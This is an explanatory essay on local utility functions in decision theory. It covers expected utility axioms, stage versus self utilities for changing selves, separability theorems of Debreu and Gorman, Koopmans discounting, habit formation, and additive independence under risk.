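# Utility functions for single times: whether they express preferences and how they combine into a rule for decisions

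## What is a local utility function, and how does it differ from an ordinary one?

A utility function represents preferences as numbers, with higher numbers for things a person prefers more. In the ordinary theory of rational choice, it assigns numbers to complete outcomes, each of which includes everything the person cares about across all relevant times. A local utility function is indexed to a time. It either assigns a number to what happens in a single period or records how someone values things at a single moment, and a further formula, called an aggregation rule, must combine many such numbers into a basis for decision. Local utilities are used by economists who study saving, philosophers who write about people whose values change, and computer scientists who train programs by reward. Their numbers may not mean the same thing as ordinary utilities.

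### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

Preference is a comparative attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), to prefer A to B is to consider A more desirable or more worthy of choice than B. In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish three relations. Someone strictly prefers hiking to watching a film if she wants to hike more, is indifferent if she wants both equally, and weakly prefers hiking if she wants it at least as much. They treat these relations as states of mind that cause choices, while many economists use "preference" as shorthand for the choices themselves.

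A utility function represents a person's preferences when it gives A at least as high a number as B exactly when she weakly prefers A to B. If the numbers only have to meet this condition, only their order matters, so it makes no sense to average them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two 50-50 gambles, one between items numbered 2 and 4, the other between items numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But raising the 5 to a 10 keeps the four items in the same order and changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

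We can use lotteries to measure how far apart options are in someone's preferences. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To find how far Bangkok lies above Amsterdam, we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the probabilities until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens when Cardiff has a probability of 3/4, and we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4. This equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of the prizes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.

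This procedure assumes that people judge lotteries by expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s what a person's preferences must be like for that to hold. Their theorem rests on four axioms about preferences between lotteries, here in the version of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person weakly prefers at least one to the other.
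- Transitivity: if she weakly prefers L to M and M to N, she weakly prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in her ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M. (The holiday example relied on this.)
- Independence: if she weakly prefers L to M, she still does so after someone mixes the same share of a third lottery N into both, and the converse holds too, provided N does not take up the whole.

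The argument relies mainly on independence, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh motivate with a coin. She chooses L or M, and gets her choice if the coin lands tails but N if it lands heads. Suppose the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it shows heads, her choice makes no difference, and if it shows tails, she would rather have chosen L, so she should choose L.

The theorem then runs as follows. A person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that she weakly prefers L to M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M. For a lottery with outcomes o_1 to o_n and probabilities p_1 to p_n, the expected utility is

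EU(L) = p_1 u(o_1) + p_2 u(o_2) + ... + p_n u(o_n).

The theorem does not settle whether the preferences or the numbers come first, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* allows either order.

The function u is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that we can multiply all its values by the same positive number and add the same constant to each, and the new function will represent the same preferences. We could have put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, in which case Bangkok would have come out at 4. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares this with temperature. A city at 20°C is twice as hot as one at 10°C on the Celsius scale, but the Fahrenheit figures are 68 and 50, so "twice as hot" depends on the scale. Comparisons of differences stay the same when the scale changes. We can therefore meaningfully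 say that the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, but not that Cardiff has five times the utility of Amsterdam, since that ratio depends on the scale we chose.

### Complete outcomes

The theorem requires preferences over lotteries, but the prizes can be almost anything. For choices that stretch over time, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh take the prizes to be whole trajectories, which include everything that happens from start to finish. We will call such a trajectory a history and write it as (x_1, ..., x_T), where x_t is what happens in period t. The global utility function is the function on histories whose expected value the decision should maximise.

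When the four axioms are applied to histories, they assign a number to each whole history but not to its parts. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh illustrate this with a path that forks, rejoins and forks again. The axioms allow a traveller to prefer the upper branch at the second fork if she took the upper branch at the first, and the lower branch if she took the lower one. The upper branch at the second fork then has no value to her that is independent of her earlier choice.

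Assigning a utility to every possible history is also inconvenient, since ten periods with two possibilities in each make 1,024 histories. If a person could score each period separately and add the scores, she would need only twenty numbers. Much of the appeal of local utilities comes from this saving.

### The time of what is valued and the time of the valuer

Schwarz's 2024 essay *Aggregating utility across time* describes a chess player who wants to win but also enjoys some games more than others. She may like an unfamiliar position at move 23, or having surprised her opponent at move 38. A model whose only outcomes are winning and not winning leaves out these pleasures. Schwarz describes two ways to include them. One treats the entire game as the outcome, so that its utility reflects how much she prefers that game to other complete games. The other, which he says is popular in AI, gives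 her some utility at each stage of the game and adds up these utilities.

Suppose the win is worth 100, the unfamiliar position 3 and the surprise 2. The total of 105 is the value of a complete game, so it could be an ordinary utility. It is less clear what preference the 3 could express, because she never chooses a move 23 without a game around it. Her preference between two games that differ only at move 23 may not tell us, since the gap between them could depend on the rest of the game. For example, an unfamiliar position may delight her less if she has already had ten of them. Reading the 3 as her preference about move 23 assumes that the other moves make no difference to it, which is called separability.

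The 3 is a stage utility, a number assigned to what happens in one period, written u_t(x_t). The index t shows when the thing being valued happens. The player's tastes stay the same throughout.

The index can also give the time at which the person does the valuing. Pettigrew describes Aneri, who is choosing between training for the police and a job as a conservation officer. She now values conformity a little more than self-direction, and she expects that life in the police would lead her to value conformity much more. If so, Aneri now and Aneri in ten years can rank the same two careers, each taken whole, differently. A self utility, written U_t(x_1, ..., x_T), represents how the person at time t values whole histories. The term "local utility" covers both stage and self utilities, although Pettigrew applies it to the values a person holds at a time, in contrast to global or "decision-making"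 utilities.

Stage utilities and self utilities depart from the ordinary theory in different ways. A stage utility scores fragments of histories, to which the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, applied to histories, assigns no numbers. A self utility scores the usual objects. If Aneri's preferences at age thirty satisfy the four axioms, then U_30 is an ordinary utility function. But she has another utility function at forty, and the theory has no rule for a person with two.

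One might reply that there is nothing to combine, because Aneri's present utilities already cover everything she cares about now, including how much weight she wants to give her later values. On this view, she should maximise her present utilities. Pettigrew concedes this to anyone who thinks that utilities only summarise preferences. He resists it because he is a realist about utility, meaning that he thinks utilities measure a state of mind from which preferences follow.

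A little notation keeps the two times apart. Let v(s,t) be the value that the self at time s gives to what happens at time t. With two selves and two days there are four such values:

| | What happens on Monday | What happens on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's self | v(Mon, Mon): Monday as valued on Monday | v(Mon, Fri): Friday as valued in advance, on Monday |
| Friday's self | v(Fri, Mon): Monday as valued in retrospect, on Friday | v(Fri, Fri): Friday as valued on Friday |

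Each row shows how one self values the different days. If Monday's self values a history by adding up the values of its days, then U_Mon is the sum of the top row. If she doesn't value days separately, she still has a self utility, but it doesn't divide into cells. Each column shows how the different selves value one day, so a stage utility for Friday has to come from the Friday column. The choice of cell doesn't matter for the chess player, who values move 23 the same way before, during and after it, but it matters a lot for someone whose values change. The natural candidate is the diagonal cell, v(Fri, Fri), which is the value of Friday to the person living through it.

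### Lemon on Monday, chocolate on Friday

In an example from Pettigrew, a friend offers on Monday to bring him a tub of ice cream on Friday, and asks whether he wants lemon sorbet or dark chocolate. He enjoys lemon more early in the week and chocolate more on Fridays.

He should ask for chocolate. On the natural reading, his Monday and Friday selves agree about this, so neither has to give way to the other. He values the pleasure of eating on both days, but a different flavour produces it on each. If the flavour that suits the day is worth 3 and the other is worth 1, then lemon on Monday followed by chocolate on Friday totals 6, while the opposite order totals 2. Both selves can accept those figures. The stage utilities for Monday and Friday therefore differ, but the self utilities are the same.

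"He prefers lemon on Monday" could also mean that on Monday he wants Friday's tub to be lemon. In that case v(Mon, Fri) is higher for lemon, v(Fri, Fri) is higher for chocolate, and the selves really are in conflict. That would be an odd attitude to have about ice cream. Pettigrew's brother, who loathed broccoli, once objected to learning to like it because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. The joke is that he applies his present dislike to a meal he would enjoy by then.

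On the view Pettigrew calls the Unchanging Utility Solution, every apparent change of values is like the ice cream, because Aneri has one constant value, getting whatever she endorses at the time, and only the things that satisfy it change. In the table, this means scoring a life by its diagonal, so that each moment counts for what it is worth to the self who lives it.

Pettigrew accepts the analysis for ice cream but rejects it as a general account, partly because of a would-be novelist he calls Chinara. While she is writing, she will care a great deal about having written a book and very little for the process. Once the book exists, she will stop caring. He thinks it must at least be permissible for her to write it. In a version with invented numbers, she writes for two years and lives one year afterwards. Each writing self gives 10 to the existence of the book in the third year and 0 to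 everything else. The third-year self gives 0 to all of it. If Chinara doesn't write, each of her three selves gives 1 to each of the three years. If we add only the scores that each self gives to its own year, writing gets 0 and not writing gets 3. But if each self scores the whole history and we add those scores, writing gets 10 + 10 + 0 = 20 and not writing gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. So adding stage utilities and adding self utilities can recommend opposite choices to the same person. Pettigrew doesn't object to the second kind of sum, which is a special case of the view he defends.

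Neither sum, though, follows from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Suppose Monday's self assigns utilities of 3 and 1 to two histories, while Friday's self assigns them 1 and 2. The totals are 4 and 3, so the first history ranks higher. If we multiply Friday's numbers by three, her preferences stay the same, since a utility function is unique only up to such changes. But the totals become 6 and 7, and the second history now ranks higher. This problem arises because the two functions can be rescaled separately. A single global utility function avoids it, since any change of scale affects every history alike.

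Anyone who wants to use local utilities to make decisions therefore has to explain whether a local utility represents a preference and, if so, a preference between what. They also have to explain what justifies adding local utilities together.

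## Does the utility of one period represent a preference?

The utility of one period can represent a preference, but only one based on comparing whole histories. Suppose the chess player prefers a game with the unfamiliar position at move 23 to a game that differs only at that move, and would do so however the rest of the game went. She then has a preference about move 23 that can be represented by a number. The results below concern histories that are certain to occur, because lotteries over histories need further assumptions.

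### Holding the other periods fixed

Suppose someone eats out last night and tonight and can have curry or pasta each time. Tonight she would rather have whichever dish she didn't have last night. With last night's meal listed first, she prefers (curry, pasta) to (curry, curry), and (pasta, curry) to (pasta, pasta).

This is not irrational. Given last night's meal, she has a definite ranking of tonight's meals, which is a conditional preference. But she has two such preferences and they conflict, so a stage utility for tonight would need u_2(pasta) > u_2(curry) to fit one and u_2(curry) > u_2(pasta) to fit the other.

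Her friend prefers pasta tonight whatever he ate last night, so we can rank tonight's meals for him without specifying last night's. In general, we can say that x_t is at least as good as y_t in period t if a history containing x_t is at least as good as an otherwise identical history containing y_t. Separability guarantees that this ranking is the same whatever happens in the other periods. Any u_t that ranks the outcomes in this order represents a preference about period t.

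One could object that preferences between single outcomes come first, since people know whether they like pasta without thinking about histories. Harvey and Østerdal (2007), in *Integral-Value Models for Outcomes over Continuous Time*, consider defining these preferences independently and then linking them to preferences between histories. They instead derive them from preferences between histories, arguing that an outcome has to take up time before anyone can experience it. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, postulate a ranking for each period and require the overall ranking to agree with it when all else is equal. The two approaches are equivalent if every combination of outcomes is possible. Under either approach, a liking for pasta that reverses after a pasta dinner can't serve as a ranking for the period.

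### From separability to a sum

Even if every period has its own ranking, we may not be able to add the utilities. Suppose someone scores each day of a three-day holiday with a positive number and values the holiday at x_1 + x_2 × x_3, because good second and third days enhance each other. A higher score on any day always makes the holiday better, so each day has its own ranking. Now suppose the first two days could score either 1 and 3 or 3 and 2. If the third day scores 1, the first pair makes the holiday worth 4 and the second makes it worth 5. If the third day scores 4, the values are 13 and 11. Which pair is better depends on the third day, which would be impossible if the holiday were ranked by a sum of daily utilities.

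This can't happen if a sum of stage utilities represents her preferences, because the third day's utility is the same on both sides and cancels out. A sum therefore requires every set of periods to be separable, including pairs and larger groups. *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) calls this joint independence.

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 that joint independence is also nearly enough. His theorem, for three or more periods, makes these assumptions:

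- The person's preferences between histories are complete, transitive and continuous, where continuity means that tiny changes to a history don't make its place in the ranking jump.
- The possible outcomes in each period form a connected range without gaps, like amounts of money, and any outcome in one period can occur with any outcomes in the others.
- At least three periods matter to her, in the sense that changing what happens in them sometimes makes a history better or worse.
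- Every set of periods is separable.

It follows that there are continuous functions u_1, ..., u_T such that she weakly prefers one history to another exactly when it has at least as high a value of

u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + ... + u_T(x_T).

We can get numbers that are meaningful to add from rankings alone. *Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Abdellaoui and Gonzales, 2013) describes how to construct them for a closely related theorem. We take two outcomes in period 2, such as a plain dinner and a good one, and use the gap in value between them as the unit for measuring the value of money in period 1. Suppose that £120 today with a plain dinner tomorrow is exactly as good to someone as £100 today with a good dinner tomorrow. Then the step from £100 to £120 is worth one unit. If £145 with a plain dinner is as good as £120 with a good one, the step from £120 to £145 is also worth one unit. By repeating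 this, and then using smaller gaps as units, we can build up a scale for today's money.

With only two periods, we need an extra condition. Joint independence then says no more than that each period has its own ranking, which leaves the trade-offs between them too free. Suppose someone scores two evenings, adds the scores, and then counts the worse evening a second time. A better score on either evening always improves the pair. The pair (1, 1) comes to 3, the same as (0, 3), and (0, 4) comes to 4, the same as (2, 1). If a sum represented her preferences, we would have

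u_1(1) + u_2(1) = u_1(0) + u_2(3), and
u_1(0) + u_2(4) = u_1(2) + u_2(1).

Adding these equations and cancelling the common terms leaves u_1(1) + u_2(4) = u_1(2) + u_2(3), so she would have to be indifferent between (1, 4) and (2, 3). But these pairs have values of 6 and 7, so she isn't. The Thomsen condition rules out such cases by requiring the third indifference whenever the first two hold. With three or more periods, the condition isn't needed because the separability of pairs of periods already constrains the trade-offs enough.

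Checking every set of periods for separability would be tedious, since ten periods have 1,022 subsets that are neither empty nor complete. In 1968 the economist William Gorman showed that if two separable sets of periods overlap and neither contains the other, then, under conditions like Debreu's, their union, their overlap and the parts outside the overlap are all separable too. For ten periods, it is therefore enough to check the nine pairs of neighbouring periods.

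This also means that modest-looking assumptions can have strong implications. Mongin and Pivato consider a plan that specifies amounts of several goods in several periods. They assume a ranking of the baskets available in each period and a ranking of the streams of each good over time. Monday's basket and the stream of coffee overlap in Monday's coffee, so Gorman's result makes everything separable, and the plan's value must be a sum with one term for each good in each period. But then the value of more sugar on Monday can't depend on the amount of coffee that day, and economists can no longer call some goods complements and others substitutes. Mongin and Pivato accept that a reader may treat their result as an impossibility theorem and reject the assumptions.

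### What the common unit expresses

If u_1, ..., u_T represent someone's preferences by their sum, then any other functions that do so have the form

v_t = a u_t + b_t,

where a is positive and the same for every period, while b_t can differ from one period to the next. We can shift each function separately because this adds the same total to every history.

We therefore can't compare levels of utility between periods. If Monday's outcome has a utility of 5 and Friday's has a utility of 3, this doesn't mean that Monday was the better day, since adding 10 to all of Friday's utilities would represent the same preferences. We can still say that an improvement on Monday is worth twice as much as an improvement on Friday, because adding a constant to one day's utilities doesn't change the differences between them, and multiplying both days' utilities by the same positive number doesn't change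 the ratio of those differences.

Changing the scale of one period by itself is not allowed. Consider two histories, A with stage utilities (3, 1) and B with stage utilities (1, 2), and triple the utilities of the second period:

| History | u_1 | u_2 | Sum | Sum with u_2 tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

A ranks higher overall before the change, and B ranks higher after it. But the ranking within each period doesn't change. A's outcome is better in period 1 and B's is better in period 2, so we can't tell from those two rankings alone which column of sums is right.

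Earlier, these numbers were the utilities of Monday's self and Friday's self, and nothing determined how large Friday's unit should be. Here one person ranks whole histories. If she prefers A, the loss from 3 to 1 in the first period matters more to her than the gain from 1 to 2 in the second, so the tripled numbers misrepresent her preference. The common unit expresses such preferences about giving up something in one period to get something in another.

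The order of the numbers in u_t represents a person's preferences about period t, but the sizes of the gaps between them represent preferences about trade-offs between period t and other periods. How a person ranks Friday's outcomes, with the other days held fixed, therefore doesn't determine the gaps.

These preferences also don't require us to add stage utilities. If we replace each stage utility u with 2 to the power u and multiply, A gets 8 × 2 = 16 and B gets 2 × 4 = 8, so A still ranks higher. Abdellaoui and Gonzales note that taking logarithms turns a product of positive utilities into a sum. The two formulas therefore describe the same preferences over histories without risk.

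### From stationarity to discounting

Debreu's theorem allows the functions for different periods to be quite unlike each other. Economists usually work with something much simpler, a single function u whose weight shrinks by a constant factor ρ from each period to the next:

u(x_1) + ρ u(x_2) + ρ² u(x_3) + ...

Paul Samuelson introduced discounting of this kind in 1937. Harvey and Østerdal (2005), in *Preferences Between Continuous Streams of Events*, point out that he assumed people maximise such a total and didn't derive this from conditions on their preferences. Tjalling Koopmans supplied a derivation. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), he considered histories that never end and showed that some simple postulates imply impatience, a preference for having good things sooner, at least for broad classes of histories.

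The most distinctive postulate is stationarity. If two histories begin with the same outcome, deleting that outcome from both and moving everything else one period earlier does not change which history is better. In symbols, a person weakly prefers (c, x_1, x_2, ...) to (c, y_1, y_2, ...) exactly when she weakly prefers (x_1, x_2, ...) to (y_1, y_2, ...), for any c. The HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* gives the example of someone who prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow. By stationarity, she must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two apples in 31 days. She makes both comparisons today, and stationarity does not determine what she will prefer once the 30 days have passed.

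The derivation, in the version that Bleichrodt and colleagues give, goes as follows.

1. Assume that the ranking of what happens in the first two periods doesn't depend on what comes later. Put the same outcome in front of every history, so that everything moves back by one period. By stationarity the ranking stays the same, so periods 2 and 3 are separable too. Repeating this gives us every pair of neighbouring periods.
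2. Stationarity also makes the ranking of everything from period 2 onwards independent of what happens in period 1. By the same reasoning, everything from period 3 onwards is separable, and so on.
3. These sets overlap, so by Gorman's result all sets of periods are separable. Debreu's theorem then gives us a sum, V_1(x_1) + V_2(x_2) + ... (Bleichrodt and colleagues first do this for histories that become constant after some period, and then extend it to others.)
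4. Take the history (x_1, x_2, ...) and place a fixed outcome in front of it. Now x_1 happens in period 2 and x_2 in period 3, so apart from a constant the value is V_2(x_1) + V_3(x_2) + ... By stationarity this sum ranks histories exactly as the original one does. But additive utilities are unique apart from shifts and a common multiplier. So a single positive number ρ must turn V_1 into V_2, V_2 into V_3, and so on, once we remove the shifts by giving some chosen outcome the value 0 in every period.
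5. If we write u for V_1, then V_2 is ρu and V_3 is ρ²u, which gives the discounted sum.

We still have to show that ρ is less than 1. Let R(c) be the value of having outcome c for ever. This is the value of having c now plus ρ times the value of having it for ever afterwards, so R(c) = u(c) + ρR(c). If ρ were 1, u(c) would have to be 0 for every outcome, and the first period wouldn't matter. If ρ were more than 1, we would have R(c) = u(c)/(1 − ρ), which falls as u(c) rises. Someone with such preferences would prefer cake to bread for any finite number of days, but bread to cake for ever. Bleichrodt and colleagues exclude this with a condition they call tail robustness, which requires a sufficiently remote future to have little effect on preference.

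This last step relies on there being infinitely many periods. Mongin and Pivato prove a version for finitely many periods, in which stationarity still makes the weights change by a constant factor, but they have to assume impatience separately to get a factor below 1. A person with a ten-year horizon could give each year 10 per cent more weight than the one before and still satisfy stationarity.

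The endless future also caused a technical problem in Koopmans's treatment. If ρ is 1/2, a history with utilities 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a discounted utility of 1 in every period, so its total is infinite. Koopmans required people to rank all histories, and Bleichrodt and colleagues show that his axioms then imply that u is bounded, even without his postulate that there is a best and a worst history. They avoid this by requiring a ranking only of histories whose discounted total is finite, which they identify by conditions on preferences alone.

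In a discounted sum, the function u gives the ranking within each period, and the single number ρ gives the preferences between periods, as the common unit did in Debreu's theorem. This is convenient but rather rigid. Becker and Boyd (2002) observe in *Recursive Utility* that a consumer with a constant ρ who faces a fixed interest rate will try to save or borrow without limit unless her impatience exactly matches the interest rate. Among households that differ in patience, the most patient one eventually owns all the capital.

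Becker and Boyd survey a weaker theory that keeps the separation between the present and the whole future but drops the separability of the first two periods. The value of a history then has the form

U(x_1, x_2, ...) = W(x_1, U(x_2, x_3, ...)),

where W combines what happens now with the value of everything afterwards. Impatience can vary with what the person consumes. There is still a preference about the future taken as a whole, independent of what happens now, but it needn't break up into a sum of stage utilities.

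### Sequences and habits

People's preferences often don't fit these conditions. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) report in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* that impatience and separability both fail when people choose between sequences that are described explicitly.

In 1991 the same two researchers had asked people about dinners at a fancy French restaurant and a Greek one. Of the 86 per cent who preferred the French dinner, 80 per cent wanted it at the earlier of two dates. But when they chose the order of a French dinner and a Greek dinner, 57 per cent wanted the French one last. Since 80 and 57 add up to more than 100, some must have wanted the French dinner early when it was the only dinner but last when it was paired with the Greek one.

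A discounted sum can't accommodate this, since with ρ below 1 the better dinner should come first in both cases. The answers don't clearly violate separability, though, because no period stays the same across the options. Suppose that on the earlier date a French dinner is worth 8, a Greek one 5 and a dinner at home 0, while on the later date they are worth 6, 1 and 0. A French dinner alone is then better early, by 8 to 6, but when both dinners are included, Greek then French is better than French then Greek, by 11 to 9. These stage utilities are odd, but simply adding them reproduces both answers.

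George Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman found in 1991 that 83 per cent of respondents preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. This preference is hard to reconcile with impatience, but a sum of yearly utilities that gives more weight to later years would produce it.

A direct test of separability changes only what the options have in common. Suppose someone planning three weekends can have a French dinner on the first and eat at home on the second, or the reverse. Separability requires her to make the same choice whether she will eat at home on the third weekend or have a lobster dinner then. But if she likes to spread out her treats, she might choose the French dinner on the second weekend when she will eat at home on the third, and on the first when she will have lobster on the third. She always prefers the French dinner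 to eating at home on any single weekend, but her ranking of pairs of weekends changes, as with the three-day holiday.

I think the hardest question about the dinner answers is whether they reveal a ranking of histories at all.

When the researchers replaced the Greek dinner with a dinner at home, they saw a similar pattern. But most people who go to a French restaurant on one of two evenings will eat at home on the other, so the question about a single dinner and the question about a sequence describe nearly the same histories. If the answers differ, they depend partly on whether the question draws attention to the sequence. That would be a problem for applying Debreu's theorem even before considering separability, because the theorem requires a stable ranking of histories.

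Habits don't depend on wording in this way. For some goods, what a person consumes today affects the utility of what she consumes tomorrow, which Mongin and Pivato describe as a classic objection to separability over time. Suppose that tea is always worth 2 to someone, while coffee is worth 3 if she had coffee the day before and 1 if she had tea. Then on Tuesday she prefers whichever she drank on Monday. As with curry and pasta, she has no single ranking of Tuesday's drinks, although here repetition makes coffee more attractive.

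Weaker habits change the trade-offs between periods but not the ranking within each period. Someone may prefer more income to less whatever she earned before, but mind a low income much more if she has just got used to a high one. How much income she would give up in year three to avoid a cut in year two then depends on her income in year one. The recursive theory doesn't help with this, because it too requires the ranking of futures to be independent of the past.

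### Describing each period more fully

A natural reply is that our descriptions of the periods leave out too much. Coffee on Tuesday is either coffee after coffee or coffee after tea. If we include the previous drink in the description, we can assign 3 to coffee after coffee, 1 to coffee after tea, and 2 to tea after either, and add the periods' utilities again. Mongin and Pivato mention this strategy and say that redescribing attributes that depend on each other can sometimes make them independent.

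When only the recent past matters, this can work well in practice. Suppose again that there are ten periods with two possibilities in each. If only the previous period matters, we need 2 stage utilities for the first period and 4 for each of the other nine. That makes 38, compared with 20 under separability and 1,024 for scoring every history. The assumption that only the previous period matters is also a claim about the person, and it would be false if what she drank two days ago made a difference.

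But we can't keep adding to the descriptions whenever separability fails. If each period's description includes the entire past, we need 2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024 = 2,046 numbers, about twice as many as if we had scored the histories directly. Any preferences will also fit, because we can give every period except the last a utility of 0 and let the last period's utility be the value of the whole history, which its description now contains. We could then learn nothing about what a person prefers from the fact that their preferences are separable.

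Debreu's theorem no longer supports even the modest version, because it assumes that any outcome in one period can occur with any outcomes in the others. If Tuesday's outcome is "coffee, after tea the day before", Monday's outcome can't be coffee. Abdellaoui and Gonzales defend the assumption in ordinary cases by saying that the person only needs to be able to imagine the outcomes, even if they will never happen. The person can't imagine this combination, though, because it is contradictory. Mongin and Pivato don't assume that every combination is possible, but their results still require that each quantity can change slightly while the others stay the same. Monday's amount of coffee can't change this way if Tuesday's description includes it.

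This affects what the stage utilities mean. Suppose that on Monday coffee is worth 1 and tea is worth 2, with Tuesday's utilities as before. Two days of coffee come to 4, coffee then tea to 3, tea then coffee to 3, and two days of tea to 4. If we add 5 to Monday's coffee and subtract 5 from both of Tuesday's outcomes that come after coffee, every history keeps its total. But Monday's coffee is now worth 6 and tea is still worth 2, so the ranking of Monday's drinks has reversed. The person's preferences between histories fit both sets of numbers, so they no longer settle which drink is better on Monday.

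## Can stage utilities be added when outcomes are uncertain?

The sum of a person's stage utilities can rank histories correctly when outcomes are certain but still misrepresent her preferences between lotteries. We can add the utilities and take the expected value only if she doesn't care whether good outcomes in one period come with good or bad outcomes in another.

Suppose each of someone's next two years will be either good, with a stage utility of 10, or bad, with a stage utility of 0. Suppose also that when outcomes are certain, the sum of the stage utilities ranks histories exactly as she does. She has to choose between two lotteries. Lottery A gives her an equal chance of two good years or two bad years. Lottery B gives her one good year and one bad year, and a coin toss decides which comes first. The expected sum is 10 for both.

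But she may prefer B because it rules out two bad years. Her global utility could be the square root of the sum, for example. Since a larger sum has a larger square root, this ranks certain histories as before, but it no longer ties the lotteries:

| Global utility | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10 | 10 |
| Square root of the sum | ½ × √20 + ½ × √0 ≈ 2.24 | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
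| Square of the sum | ½ × 400 + ½ × 0 = 200 | 100 |

If she only ever chose between certain histories, we couldn't tell which row describes her.

Debreu's theorem gives us a sum that ranks certain histories. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives us a global utility, G, whose expected value ranks lotteries over histories. Since both must rank certain histories in the same way,

G(x_1, ..., x_T) = φ(u_1(x_1) + ... + u_T(x_T)),

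where φ is some increasing function. Rossman and Selden (1978), in *Time Preferences, Conditional Risk Preferences, and Two-Period Cardinal Utility*, use a relation of this kind to build a utility for two periods out of someone's time preferences and her attitude to risk. Only her choices between lotteries can reveal φ, and the stage utilities are utilities in the von Neumann-Morgenstern sense only if φ is a straight line.

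### Additive independence

A person's preferences satisfy additive independence if she is indifferent between any two lotteries that give her the same chances in each period taken alone. Lotteries A and B both offer an even chance of a good year in year 1 and an even chance of a good year in year 2, so she would have to be indifferent between them.

Peter Fishburn showed in 1965 that if someone satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and any outcome in one period can occur with any outcomes in the others, then G is a sum of stage utilities if and only if additive independence holds. One direction is easy to prove. If G is a sum, its expected value is the sum of the expected stage utilities, and each of these depends only on the probabilities of outcomes in its own period, so additive independence holds.

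For the other direction, choose a reference history (r_1, ..., r_T) and set its utility at 0. Take any other history (x_1, ..., x_T) and compare two lotteries. The first gives her the whole of this history with probability 1/T and the reference history otherwise. The second picks one period at random, gives her the x outcome in that period, and gives her the reference outcomes in all the others. Under both lotteries, she gets x_t in period t with probability 1/T and r_t otherwise. By additive independence she is indifferent, so the expected utilities are equal:

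(1/T) G(x_1, ..., x_T) = (1/T) [G(x_1, r_2, ..., r_T) + ... + G(r_1, ..., r_{T−1}, x_T)].

Multiplying G by T gives a sum in which each term depends on only one period. The stage utility of x_t is the utility of a history that has x_t in period t and reference outcomes in every other period.

This argument is much shorter than the one for Debreu's theorem, and it doesn't need three periods or a gapless range of outcomes, because it uses lotteries to measure utility. The resulting stage utilities also represent her preferences between lotteries within a period, so we could measure them by varying probabilities, as we did with Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam.

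For two periods, Abdellaoui and Gonzales suggest checking the condition directly. We pick three or four evenly spaced outcomes in each period and ask whether the person is indifferent between an even chance of (x_1, x_2) or (y_1, y_2) and an even chance of (x_1, y_2) or (y_1, x_2).

### Multiplying instead of adding

Someone who fails this test may still have preferences that satisfy utility independence. They do if her ranking of lotteries over one period, with the outcomes in the other periods fixed, doesn't depend on what those outcomes are. This condition extends separability from outcomes to lotteries.

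The person who takes square roots violates it. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether her second year is good or bad. If her first year is bad, the toss is as good to her as a guaranteed second year worth 2.5, since √2.5 = ½ × √10. If her first year is good, the toss is as good as a guaranteed second year worth about 4.57, since √14.57 ≈ ½ × √20 + ½ × √10. She would therefore swap the toss for a guaranteed year worth 3 after a bad first year but not after a good one. Her ranking of lotteries over year 2 depends on how year 1 went, even though her ranking of the outcomes themselves does not.

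Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with several objectives made the case where utility independence does hold well known. The derivation, as Abdellaoui and Gonzales give it for two periods, uses the fact that a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is unique up to scale and a constant. If we fix year 2 at different levels, we get different utility functions for year 1, but they represent the same preferences between lotteries. Each must therefore be a rescaled and shifted copy of the others, and the same goes for year 2. Write a(x_1) for the utility of x_1 followed by the reference outcome, and b(x_2) for the utility of the reference outcome followed by x_2. The only form that meets both requirements is

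G(x_1, x_2) = a(x_1) + b(x_2) + k a(x_1) b(x_2),

where k is a constant. If k is 0, the utilities add. Otherwise we can multiply both sides by k and add 1, which gives a product:

1 + kG(x_1, x_2) = (1 + k a(x_1)) × (1 + k b(x_2)).

Suppose a single good year is worth 1 and two bad years are worth 0. Two good years are then worth 2 + k. If k is −½, lottery A is worth ½ × 1.5 = 0.75 and lottery B is worth 1, so she prefers B. If k is ½, A is worth 1.25 and she prefers A. If she is indifferent between A and B, k must be 0 and, given utility independence, her utilities add for all other outcomes too.

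The logarithm of the product is a sum, so she still ranks histories additively when outcomes are certain. Her φ is an exponential function of the sum of her stage utilities.

### Aversion to correlated outcomes

In 1975 Scott Richard studied people who prefer lotteries like B to lotteries like A. Economists now call them correlation averse, because they dislike lotteries in which good outcomes come together and bad outcomes come together. Under Richard's test, a person is correlation averse if a little more income in year 1 raises utility by less when income in year 2 is higher (the cross-derivative of G is negative). In the square-root example, the first good year adds 3.16 to her utility and the second adds only 1.31. When G is φ of a sum, correlation aversion means that φ bends downwards.

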